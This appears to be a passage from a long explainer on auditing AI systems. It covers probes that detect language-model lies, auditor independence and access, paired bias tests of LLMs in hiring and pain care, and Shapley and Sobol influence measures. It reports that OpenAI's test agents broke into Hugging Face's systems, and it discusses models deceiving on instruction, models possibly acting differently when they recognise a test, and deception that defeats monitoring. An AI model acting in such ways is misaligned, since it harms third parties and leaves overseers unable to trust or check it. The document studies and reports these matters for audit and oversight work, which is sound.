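For the lie-detection task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with public weights and 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the transcripts, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

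| What the probe had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

On average, having thirty times as many transcripts did not make up for lacking access to a single hidden layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the AUROC, so most of the benefit came from a small part of the model. But results varied considerably between models. With the text alone, the AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral, and for Mistral more data could compensate for the missing layers. A rule that required the same access to every model would therefore give some auditors more than they needed and others too little.

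A lie detector with an excellent AUROC can still raise many false alarms if lies are rare. For example, a detector might catch 95 percent of lies and wrongly flag 5 percent of honest replies. If 100 of 100,000 replies are lies, it flags 95 lies and 4,995 honest replies, so about 98 percent of its alarms are false.

Probes also did much worse on new kinds of lie. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie in the training data and 0.67 on others. In one new setting, models faced with potential harm chose a different answer than they did under neutral conditions, and the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More transcripts often made performance on new lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have learned to recognize the effect of an instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model lies for another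 reason. An auditor who tested such a probe only on familiar lies would greatly overestimate how well it detects new ones.

The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and learned from artificial data, so their figures are weak evidence of the numbers to expect from a real lender's model. Goyal and colleagues trained the fairness probe on 1,155 models whose true gaps they knew, while a real auditor usually has one system and doesn't know its true gap. But a better method than their probes might achieve more with the same resources. They also did not test access to weights, training data or documents, so their finding that deeper access can soon stop helping applies only to hidden layers. It doesn't settle whether much of the access Casper and colleagues asked for would help.

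### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Access affects what an auditor can find, but whether the public hears about the findings depends partly on who selects and pays the auditor, who sets the questions and who controls publication. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence on this in fields with a longer history of audits, including finance, environmental protection and health care.

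In a two-year randomized trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when paid from a common fund than when paid by the firms they audited. Car owners who can choose their own inspectors tend to choose lenient ones. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Many observers think Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to the overstatement. Familiarity can also make auditors lenient. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were easier on firms they had inspected before. Replacing auditors regularly might help, but the evidence is mixed, because an auditor who knows a firm well also understands its records better.

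Every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed in these fields gave auditors some access to confidential information. In AI, companies have often set the terms themselves. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation for just one of its assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Another hiring company, Pymetrics, helped decide which questions its auditors would ask. Raji and colleagues argue that if a company selects the auditor, pays them and decides the audit's scope, and little happens afterward, the audit may be no different in practice from an internal one. They would prefer a regulator or accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay.

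Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any intentional concealment |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud |
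| 3 | Years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. As of January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. Their cost figures are loose estimates. Some of the authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in the market they describe.

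To keep auditors independent, the paper calls for lead auditors to own no shares in the company they audit, and for people who move between companies and auditors to wait before taking part in audits. It also says that payment must not depend on the findings. It acknowledges that these rules aren't enough, because an auditor may still expect a favorable report to lead to more work or continued access. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

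### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. OpenAI agreed to an outside review, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, a nonprofit, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI, though they used its models for free to analyze the evidence.

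The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The agreement ruled out examining whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the agents' behavior had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate (METR, 2026). The reviewers could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data, and OpenAI provided more on several occasions.

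The review would have had much weaker evidence if it had ended after the two days originally planned. OpenAI invited the reviewers back twice to deal with gaps in the data, and the reviewers revised the report substantially each time. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. By the end, they had about 1,300 and had verified that these covered the vast majority of the relevant activity.

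OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They were grateful for the cooperation and considered the exercise an excellent precedent. Because they published the terms, readers can see that the reviewers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards and that the report does not endorse them.

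The terms of access can vary between reviews. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an open model, a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its text for OpenAI's approval. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for evaluators who work inside AI companies to have full editorial control and to disclose what access they received and on what terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that month that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. But Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar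 with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over publication. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that members of the AI Evaluator Forum have close ties to the AI industry through their funders and staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the Forum's independence standard for overlooking recent employment at an audited company and pending job offers from it. The standard also can't stop a company from using the prospect of future access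 to influence a current evaluation. These criticisms give reasons to doubt the safeguards, but they don't show that any particular evaluator changed its findings.

A government auditor would not depend financially on the company, but it could face political pressure. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which is supposed to be independent, have been reporting informally to the White House.

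## Changing one input and comparing the results

An outsider with only black-box access can still run a paired test by submitting the same case twice with one input changed and comparing the outputs. For example, a residents' group that suspects the lender of penalizing people who have recently moved to the area could submit two applications that differ only in how long the applicant has lived there.

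The group first chooses length of residence as the input to change and the decision as the output to compare. It then builds pairs of applications that have the same income and payment history and differ only in length of residence. The lender's model allows only four such pairs. The group submits both applications in each pair and counts the pairs in which the decisions differ. It finds none with the threshold at 70 and one with the threshold at 50.

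The group can stop there, because it has tried every pair and the formula always returns the same result for the same application. With a system that reads résumés, the tester can try only a sample of pairs, and the system may return different results for the same input. The tester also has to check whether the differences favor one side more often than would be expected by chance.

### From newspaper advertisements to language models

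The best-known model for these tests is a field experiment on hiring. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, randomly assigning each a White-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, reports one callback for about every 10 résumés with a White-sounding name and one for about every 15 with an African-American-sounding name.

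Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing from the employer by 2.1 percentage points. The average gap between men and women was not statistically significant, but the gap varied widely between companies, with some favoring men and others favoring women. An average near zero can therefore hide a good deal of unequal treatment.

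A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, so field experimenters compare averages over many applications. A language model normally doesn't remember earlier, separate requests, so a tester can give it both versions of each résumé in separate requests and compare the two answers.

### A worked example with 24,024 pairs

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models this way. They used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model played a hiring manager, assessed one candidate at a time, and answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

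GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the candidate with the White-coded name, and in 443 only the one with the Black-coded name. If b and c stand for these two counts and n for the number of pairs, the gap in the callback rate is

Gap = (b − c) / n = (953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points

To find out whether chance could explain the gap, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs with different answers. If neither group had an advantage, each of those 1,396 pairs would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would favor each side. The test statistic measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

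χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

If there were no real advantage, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20, and 10.83 about one time in 1,000. A value of 186 practically rules out chance. But the test assumes that the pairs are independent, and here four pairs come from each advertisement. Gao and colleagues therefore also calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole advertisements, which gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 percentage points.

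The table shows the results for five of the models. A positive gap means the model favored White-coded names. The last column gives the formula's result for the published counts.

| Model | Released | Only White-coded name accepted (b) | Only Black-coded name accepted (c) | Gap, percentage points | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 186 |
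| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 143 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 0.6 |

Of the 13 models released from 2024 on, nine significantly favored Black-coded names and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results, including the one for Gemini-2.5-flash, lose significance after correcting for testing 14 models. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender favored women, by up to 5.80 points.

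Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected a bias learned from human text and then moved toward neutrality. They may be right, but they did not test this explanation, and their before-and-after comparison has only one "before" model.

They also describe GPT-3.5-turbo's gap as larger than the one among human employers, citing 1.6 points from the experiment by Kline and colleagues. But that study's abstract gives 2.1 points, which is about the same as the model's gap. Percentage points are also a poor basis for this comparison because GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91 percent of candidates. Its White-coded candidates got only about 2 percent more callbacks than its Black-coded ones, compared with 50 percent more in Boston and Chicago. The gap looks more serious when measured by refusals, because the model rejected roughly 10 percent of the Black-coded candidates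 and 8 percent of the White-coded ones.

### Rating candidates and ranking them

Gao and colleagues showed the models one candidate at a time and asked for a yes or no, and a different format might have produced a different result. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education costs, with names that suggested race and gender. When the models rated requests separately from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also had a small advantage. When they ranked several requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind White claimants, and the advantage for Black claimants disappeared.

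Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among the claimants. When the requests differed only in the names, the typical model split the money equally every time. In a disguised version, Lukk gave each claimant a different story and assigned each story to every group equally often. Equal splits almost vanished, and the average gap between White claimants and others grew from $36 to $121. Models may recognize the undisguised version as a test and behave accordingly, but Lukk acknowledges that an equal split is also the right answer when people differ only in name.

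Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models and fixed their main test before collecting data. They planned 36 comparisons, covering four demographic groups, three fields and three formats: a rating, a yes-or-no decision and a ranking. At the usual 5 percent significance level, 36 tests would produce nearly two false positives on average even if the models treated everyone alike. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the 36 differences was statistically significant.

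The reversal did not appear either. Black names had an advantage of 0.047 points in hiring ratings, about half of what Lukk had found, and rankings showed no detectable difference. One possible reason is that Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, while Lukk's models had to put the requests in strict order. Forcing a choice had already produced a false alarm in Chen and Xiao's résumé experiment. The five models tied every set of applications that differed only in names suggesting different races. They also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties are not evidence that the models were hiding a racial preference.

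Being listed first did raise a candidate's ranking, by 0.11 positions. That is about twice the largest demographic effect, but the margin of error is too wide to conclude that it is larger. The paper's title therefore claims more than its data support. The results mostly agreed across its three formats, and the stronger evidence that format matters comes from Lukk.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the pairing in a paired test can easily break. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, a scheduling fault assigned Black names to weaker applications. Under the original instructions, these averaged 2.96 points, against 3.39 for the applications with White names. Black names seemed to lose 0.32 rating points in the side experiment, but the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01 points once the researchers compared like with like.

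### Ten instruments and ten models

Even if one audit can't settle whether a model is biased, a buyer may want to use audits to learn which of two models is more biased. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) tested the same ten models with ten instruments that measure gender bias in occupations. Some instruments swap names or force a choice between equal candidates. Others ask the model to describe an imaginary person in a given job or work out whom a pronoun refers to.

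Eight of the instruments detected bias. The other two were no longer informative, because the models nearly always gave neutral answers. But the eight instruments' rankings of the models from most to least biased agreed no more than would be expected by chance. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.07. Mistral Large, for instance, wrote the most stereotyped descriptions of people but showed no bias when it had to choose whom to hire.

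Even the direction of the bias depended on the type of test. The models leaned toward male stereotypes when writing freely and interpreting pronouns, but toward women in forced hiring choices. Results for social class were similarly split. The models chose the candidate from a working-class background over the one from an elite background in 273 of 278 decisions, but their free writing still leaned mildly toward class stereotypes.

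Some of the disagreement could be noise, because the instruments had only 12 to 40 items each and the models were similar. Guey and colleagues estimate that one instrument would need about 248 items instead of 40 to rank such similar models reliably. They also tried six of the instruments on weaker models, expecting larger differences, and the rankings still did not agree. This suggests that the instruments measure different things, though with so few models the study could have detected only strong agreement. On this evidence, a buyer should not choose between two leading models by their scores on a single bias test.

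Refusals are also hard to score. Claude Sonnet 4 declined every forced hiring choice on the grounds that it should not decide from names alone. That is arguably the best answer, but it left the model without a score, so Guey and colleagues had to drop it from the rankings. They recommend reporting refusals separately, because counting them as unbiased would reward a model for not answering.

Results can depend on the metric, even when the pairs and the system stay the same. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), a team mostly from the staffing company ManpowerGroup tested a program that ranks résumés. For every demographic cue the team added, changes in score and in who made the shortlist stayed within tolerance. Measures of ranking stability and quality produced borderline findings, including one for the neutral baseline,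 which had no added cue.

### What a null result can show

A test can find no significant difference either because the system treats people alike or because the test is too small. Suppose Gao and colleagues had tested GPT-3.5-turbo on only 500 pairs and found differences at the same rate. About 20 pairs would have favored the White-coded name and 9 the Black-coded one, so McNemar's statistic would have been (11 − 1)² / 29 ≈ 3.4. That is below the 3.84 threshold for significance, so the audit would have found no significant bias even though the model was just as biased.

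A null result therefore needs to come with the smallest effect that the test could have detected. A common convention is the effect that the test would find four times out of five:

Smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × standard error

In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings, the standard error was 0.023 points, so they could detect a difference as small as about 0.064 points. In their hiring rankings, the standard error was 0.090 places, so the smallest difference they could detect was 0.25 places, nearly four times the penalty Lukk found. Their original ranking test could easily have missed a penalty the size of Lukk's.

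To see whether they could rule out a hiring penalty as large as Lukk's, the researchers collected more hiring rankings and ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the confidence interval lies entirely within a margin chosen beforehand. They set the margin at Lukk's 0.067 places, and the additional data let them exclude any hiring penalty larger than 0.052 places. They disclosed that they had decided to collect these data after seeing the first result. They did not collect more rankings for lending and triage, where the smallest detectable effects were 0.13 and 0.23 places, so a penalty as large as Lukk's remains possible there.

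Another check is to plant a known bias and see whether the test detects it. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a disparity of 0.50 standard deviations in the triage rankings, their analysis recovered 0.48. When they planted 0.10, it recovered 0.08, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. The check shows that the method works for large disparities, though the disputed ones were smaller.

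A tester also needs to know how often the system changes its answer when the input stays the same. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, measured this by repeating identical prompts. One small model, Ministral 3, gave a different pain rating in 35 percent of repeated pairs. Across all the models, changing the patient's race or sex typically altered answers only about half a percentage point more often than repeating the prompt did.

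GPT-5.4-mini had almost no racial gap in Gao and colleagues' test, but it still gave different answers in 1,775 pairs (7 percent), more pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo did. If the names caused those differences, many individual candidates gained or lost an interview because of their name, even though the two groups fared about equally. Gao and colleagues used the setting that makes a model choose its most likely answer, and treated the answers as deterministic. But that setting does not guarantee the same answer every time a prompt is repeated, so without a noise floor nobody can tell how many of the 1,775 differences the names caused.

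Young and Matthews' main result was also null, and it shows that a null result can be strong evidence about one output and weak evidence about another. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, mostly on 50 pain cases written by a clinician, and compared patients of other races and sexes with a White man with the same symptoms. After correction, none of the 1,386 differences was significant. On the clinician's cases, they could rule out differences in pain ratings of much more than a quarter of a point on a 10-point scale.

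For the decision to offer an opioid, they could rule out only differences above about 16 percentage points in the least certain comparison. This is not very reassuring, because one study they cite found an 11-point gap in emergency departments, where 45 percent of women and 56 percent of men received an opioid. Nine of the 17 configurations they ran on these cases offered the White man an opioid at least 95 percent of the time, which left almost no room for anyone else to be offered one more often.

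The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The share of responses recommending the high dose for the White man ranged from 6 percent in one model to 93 percent in another. A paired test of race and sex would not flag either figure, because it detects only differences between groups and misses bad treatment that is the same for every group.

### What else changes when a name changes

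A paired test is supposed to change only one input. In the lender's form this is easy, because residence is a separate yes-or-no answer. A name is also a single input, but it may suggest a person's race as well as their class, age, religion or country of origin. If a model gives a better result for Emily than for Lakisha, the test shows that the name made a difference, but not which of these associations was responsible.

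Bertrand and Mullainathan considered this objection and found little evidence that employers were inferring social class from the names. They studied employers in two American cities, so their finding may not apply to a language model. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) argues that auditors who use names must be careful in isolating causes and in what they claim, because a name rarely points to a single attribute. An auditor can safely report that a system favors candidates with distinctively White names, but needs more evidence to say that it favors them because of race.

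The objection matters more for deciding how to repair the system, and for predicting what will happen to a Black applicant named Emily, than it does to the people affected. If most people with the names a system marks down are Black, then Black applicants lose interviews whether the system associates those names with race or with poverty.

Auditors can reduce part of the problem by using more and better names. Young and Matthews used two names per group on six cases of their own. When Google's Gemma 3 rated the patients' pain, nearly all of the apparent difference between the White men and other patients came from one name, Greg Baker. Other patients scored 0.13 points higher than him on average, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh, the other White man. An audit with Greg Baker as its only White man could have mistaken the effect of one name for a racial pattern.

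A larger set of names averages out such quirks, but it can't remove an association that most of the names share. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used three lists of names with little overlap and found that models reacted to them almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.99. Auditors who use different lists can therefore expect similar results. But all three lists could carry the same hints about class, so the agreement does not show that they isolate race.

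Tonneau and colleagues also signaled race by stating it, by including a person's earlier conversations with a chatbot, and by rewriting the question in African American English. Across 14.8 million prompts, three models answered questions about health, salaries and the law whose correct answers did not depend on race or gender. For race, the researchers could compare the cues in nine combinations of model and subject. In eight of these, at least one cue clearly suggested an advantage for Black users and another clearly suggested a disadvantage. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about a third of the time without knowing it, although the majority is not necessarily right.

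Names may also be too weak a signal. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified 99 percent of users as Black when told so in the prompt, but only 9 to 36 percent when the prompt gave a distinctively Black name. A null result from names alone could therefore mean that the model treats Black and White people alike, or that it often did not detect the difference. But a cue can change a model's answers even if the model does not infer race from it. OLMo 2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models.

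Richer cues make the signal stronger but change more things at once. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptions; for example, a woman might be an "understanding" professional and a man a "technical" one. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got a higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent.

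To find out what caused the gap, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and crossed the cues, so that some versions combined a man's name, title and pronouns with the wording used for women, and others did the reverse. The total gap is then the sum of two effects:

Total gap = effect of name, title and pronouns + effect of descriptions

For the ordinary recruiter, the results were as follows, as percentages of the average salary for the female version.

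| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Descriptions | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |

The descriptions raised the male estimate in every model, so a simple comparison of the two versions would have overstated the effect of the name, title and pronouns. For the senior expert, those three cues had a significant effect only in Llama. But for the ordinary recruiter they mattered in three of the four models, so the null results from other audits do not extend to every model and output.

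The breakdown also reconciles the salary study with Gao and colleagues' test, in which GPT-4o-mini favored women for interviews by 1.85 percentage points. In the full salary study, the model favored men by about $900 a year, but no significant advantage for men remained when the descriptions were held fixed.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real people use, checking what else each one conveys, and reporting the results for each cue separately. The crossed design of the salary audit goes further by measuring how much each part of a bundle contributes. But it still treats name, title and pronouns as one cue, and even a title can convey more than gender. Replacing "Ms." with "Mrs." changed GPT-3.5's estimate of the salary gap by about $500.

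## Measuring how much each input counts

A paired test shows whether changing one input alters the output. To compare many inputs, an analyst needs an influence measure, which assigns each input a number for how much it contributes. The lender's formula gives 40 points for a steady income, 30 for a clean payment history and 10 for long residence, but these points don't fully measure influence because the 20-point bonus depends on both income and payment history. Also, few real models have a formula short enough to read.

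### Replacing an input with a random draw

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, proposed a measure that requires only black-box access and a dataset of typical inputs. The analyst first chooses a quantity of interest, Q, such as one person's score or the share of women whom a system approves. The analyst then calculates Q with the real inputs, and again with one input replaced by a random draw from the population:

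Influence of input i = Q(real inputs) − Q(same inputs, with i replaced by a random draw)

Ana's score is 50. Half the time, a random draw gives her a clean payment history, which raises her score to 100. Otherwise her score stays at 50. The average is 75, so the influence of her payment history is 50 − 75 = −25. The same calculation gives +20 for income and +5 for residence. If Q is her chance of approval instead of her score, her payment history has an influence of −0.5 and the other two inputs have none.

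The random draw doesn't depend on the person's other inputs, so it breaks their correlations with the input being replaced. Datta and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a moving company whose hiring system has inputs that include gender and weightlifting ability. Men can lift more on average, and the system approves only 20 percent of women. When an analyst replaces every woman's gender with a random value, the number of women approved doesn't change. Doing the same with lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20 percent. The system is therefore using lifting ability and not gender, and the company may be able to defend that use as a business necessity.

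Datta and colleagues also trained four types of model on American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained each type once with gender as an input and once without it. Each cell in the table gives the result with gender first, then the result without it.

| Model | Correlation of output with gender | Group disparity | Influence of gender |
|---|---|---|---|
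| Logistic regression | 0.218, 0.215 | 0.286, 0.295 | 0.036, 0 |
| Support vector machine | 0.220, 0.218 | 0.377, 0.312 | 0.044, 0 |
| Decision tree | 0.213, 0.215 | 0.302, 0.377 | 0.023, 0 |
| Random forest | 0.218, 0.215 | 0.315, 0.302 | 0.012, 0 |

The correlations hardly changed, so an auditor could not have used them to tell whether a model received gender. The influence fell to zero because replacing a value that a model doesn't receive can't change its output. A model with zero influence from gender can still treat men and women differently. Withholding gender left a large disparity in all four models and increased it in two, so other inputs must have been producing it.

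### Finding the proxies behind a gap

To find those inputs, the analyst can use the gap between the groups as the quantity of interest. Suppose that 60 percent of the lender's male applicants and 40 percent of its female applicants have a steady income, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. Men then average 50 points and women 40, although the lender never asks about gender. If the analyst replaces everyone's answer about income with a random draw from all applicants, both groups average 45 and the gap disappears. The other two inputs have no influence on the gap, so income, with an influence of 10 points, is the proxy for gender.

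In one of the census models, randomizing marital status narrowed the gap between men and women by about 0.09, more than randomizing sex itself, which narrowed it by 0.07. Randomizing a person's relationship to the rest of the household widened the gap by about 0.09.

Datta and colleagues found another input of this kind in a model that predicted whether young Americans had been arrested. Drug history was correlated with race, but randomizing it widened the racial gap in the model's predictions by 0.08, so using it had made the predictions more equal. An auditor who deleted every input correlated with race could therefore have widened the gap. Both models were demonstrations, not systems in use.

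The measure identifies a proxy but doesn't determine whether using it is acceptable. Datta and colleagues mention standardized tests, which many universities used for admissions even though the scores may be proxies for several protected attributes.

Because analysts calculate influence from real people's records, a published report could reveal something about those people. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise, so that including or leaving out any one person has little effect on the likely results. The more a single record can change a result, the more noise the analyst must add. Results for a large group need very little noise, but results for a small group can need so much that they become unreliable.

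Datta and colleagues considered the measure useless once the noise exceeded 0.005. They report that this almost never happened for women or Black people in the census data, but that it happened 8 percent of the time for the 311 people in the American Indian and Eskimo category and 13 percent of the time for the 271 people whose race was listed as "other". A regulator who wants to protect small minorities may therefore get the least reliable reports about them.

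### Dividing up Ana's score

Ana's score of 50 is five points above the average of 45, but her three influences, +20, −25 and +5, sum to zero. The two figures differ because the bonus depends on two inputs together, and the method changes only one input at a time.

The method can also miss an influence altogether. For an applicant with neither a steady income nor a clean payment history, replacing either input alone never leads to approval, so neither has any measured influence, even though replacing both could get the applicant the loan. In the census data, no single input had any measured influence on the classification for more than half of the 19,537 people whom Datta and colleagues examined.

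Their solution was the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. For Ana, the calculation starts from the average score of 45, the best guess when nothing is known about an applicant. The analyst then reveals Ana's inputs one by one and records how much each changes the expected score. The changes depend on the order, so the analyst tries every order and averages the changes for each input.

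| Order of revealing | Income | Payments | Residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, payments, residence | +25 | −25 | +5 |
| Income, residence, payments | +25 | −25 | +5 |
| Residence, income, payments | +25 | −25 | +5 |
| Payments, income, residence | +20 | −20 | +5 |
| Payments, residence, income | +20 | −20 | +5 |
| Residence, payments, income | +20 | −20 | +5 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+22.5** | **−22.5** | **+5** |

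Income counts for more when it comes before payments, because at that point Ana might still qualify for the bonus. The three averages now account for her whole score: 45 + 22.5 − 22.5 + 5 = 50.

For n inputs, let v(S) be the expected output when the analyst knows only the inputs in the set S. The Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

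Datta and colleagues justify this choice with a theorem showing that the Shapley value is the only way to assign credit that meets three conditions: inputs with identical effects get equal credit, the credits add up to the total, and an input that contributes more in every combination gets more credit. SHAP, a popular set of tools for explaining models, is also based on the Shapley value.

In one example, a census model classified a 23-year-old man born in Vietnam as having a low income, even though he had reported $14,344 in capital gains. Only 2.1 percent of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes, so he might have suspected that his ethnicity or country of origin was responsible. His Shapley values showed instead that the most influential inputs were his marital status, relationship to the household and education. The other model classified a young Black man with no history of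 drug use or smoking as having been arrested, and his most influential input was race.

A Shapley value does not predict what would happen if an input changed. Ana's payment history has a value of −22.5, but clearing it would raise her score by 50 points, because she would gain the 30 points for payments and the bonus. Losing her steady income would lower her score by 40 points, not 22.5. An applicant who reads the values as advice will underestimate both effects.

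### What makes scores differ between applicants

A regulator may care less about Ana than about which inputs drive the system as a whole. Sobol indices answer this by dividing up the variance of the output, which measures how widely the scores are spread around their average. The index of a single input is

S(i) = Var( E[score | input i] ) / Var(score)

To compute the numerator, the analyst replaces each score with the average for everyone who gave the same answer to question i, then takes the variance of the results. Applicants with a steady income average 70 points and those without average 20. Both averages are 25 points from the overall mean of 45, so income accounts for a variance of 25² = 625. The total variance of the eight possible scores is 1,075.

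| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 625 | 58.1% |
| Payments | 400 | 37.2% |
| Residence | 25 | 2.3% |
| Interaction of income and payments | 25 | 2.3% |

Neither income nor payments alone explains the interaction, which comes from the bonus. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) describes two ways to account for it while giving each input a single number. The total index adds the whole interaction to both inputs, which gives income 60.5 percent and payments 39.5 percent, so the shares, including residence, add up to more than 100 percent. Shapley effects apply the Shapley value to variance and split the interaction equally, which gives income 59.3 percent and payments 38.4 percent.

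Ana's Shapley values show how many points each input added to or subtracted from her score, relative to the average. The Sobol indices show how much each input contributes to the variation in scores among applicants, but not whether it raises or lowers them. Income and payments moved Ana's score by equal amounts in opposite directions, yet income explains much more of the variation among applicants.

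An input can also have a low Sobol index because people hardly differ on it. If every applicant had a steady income, income would explain none of the variance, even though any applicant who lost it would score at least 40 points lower.

The results also depend on which output the analyst studies. If the analyst studies the approval decision instead of the score, income, payments and their interaction each explain a third of the variance, and residence explains none of it.

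### The cost of the calculation

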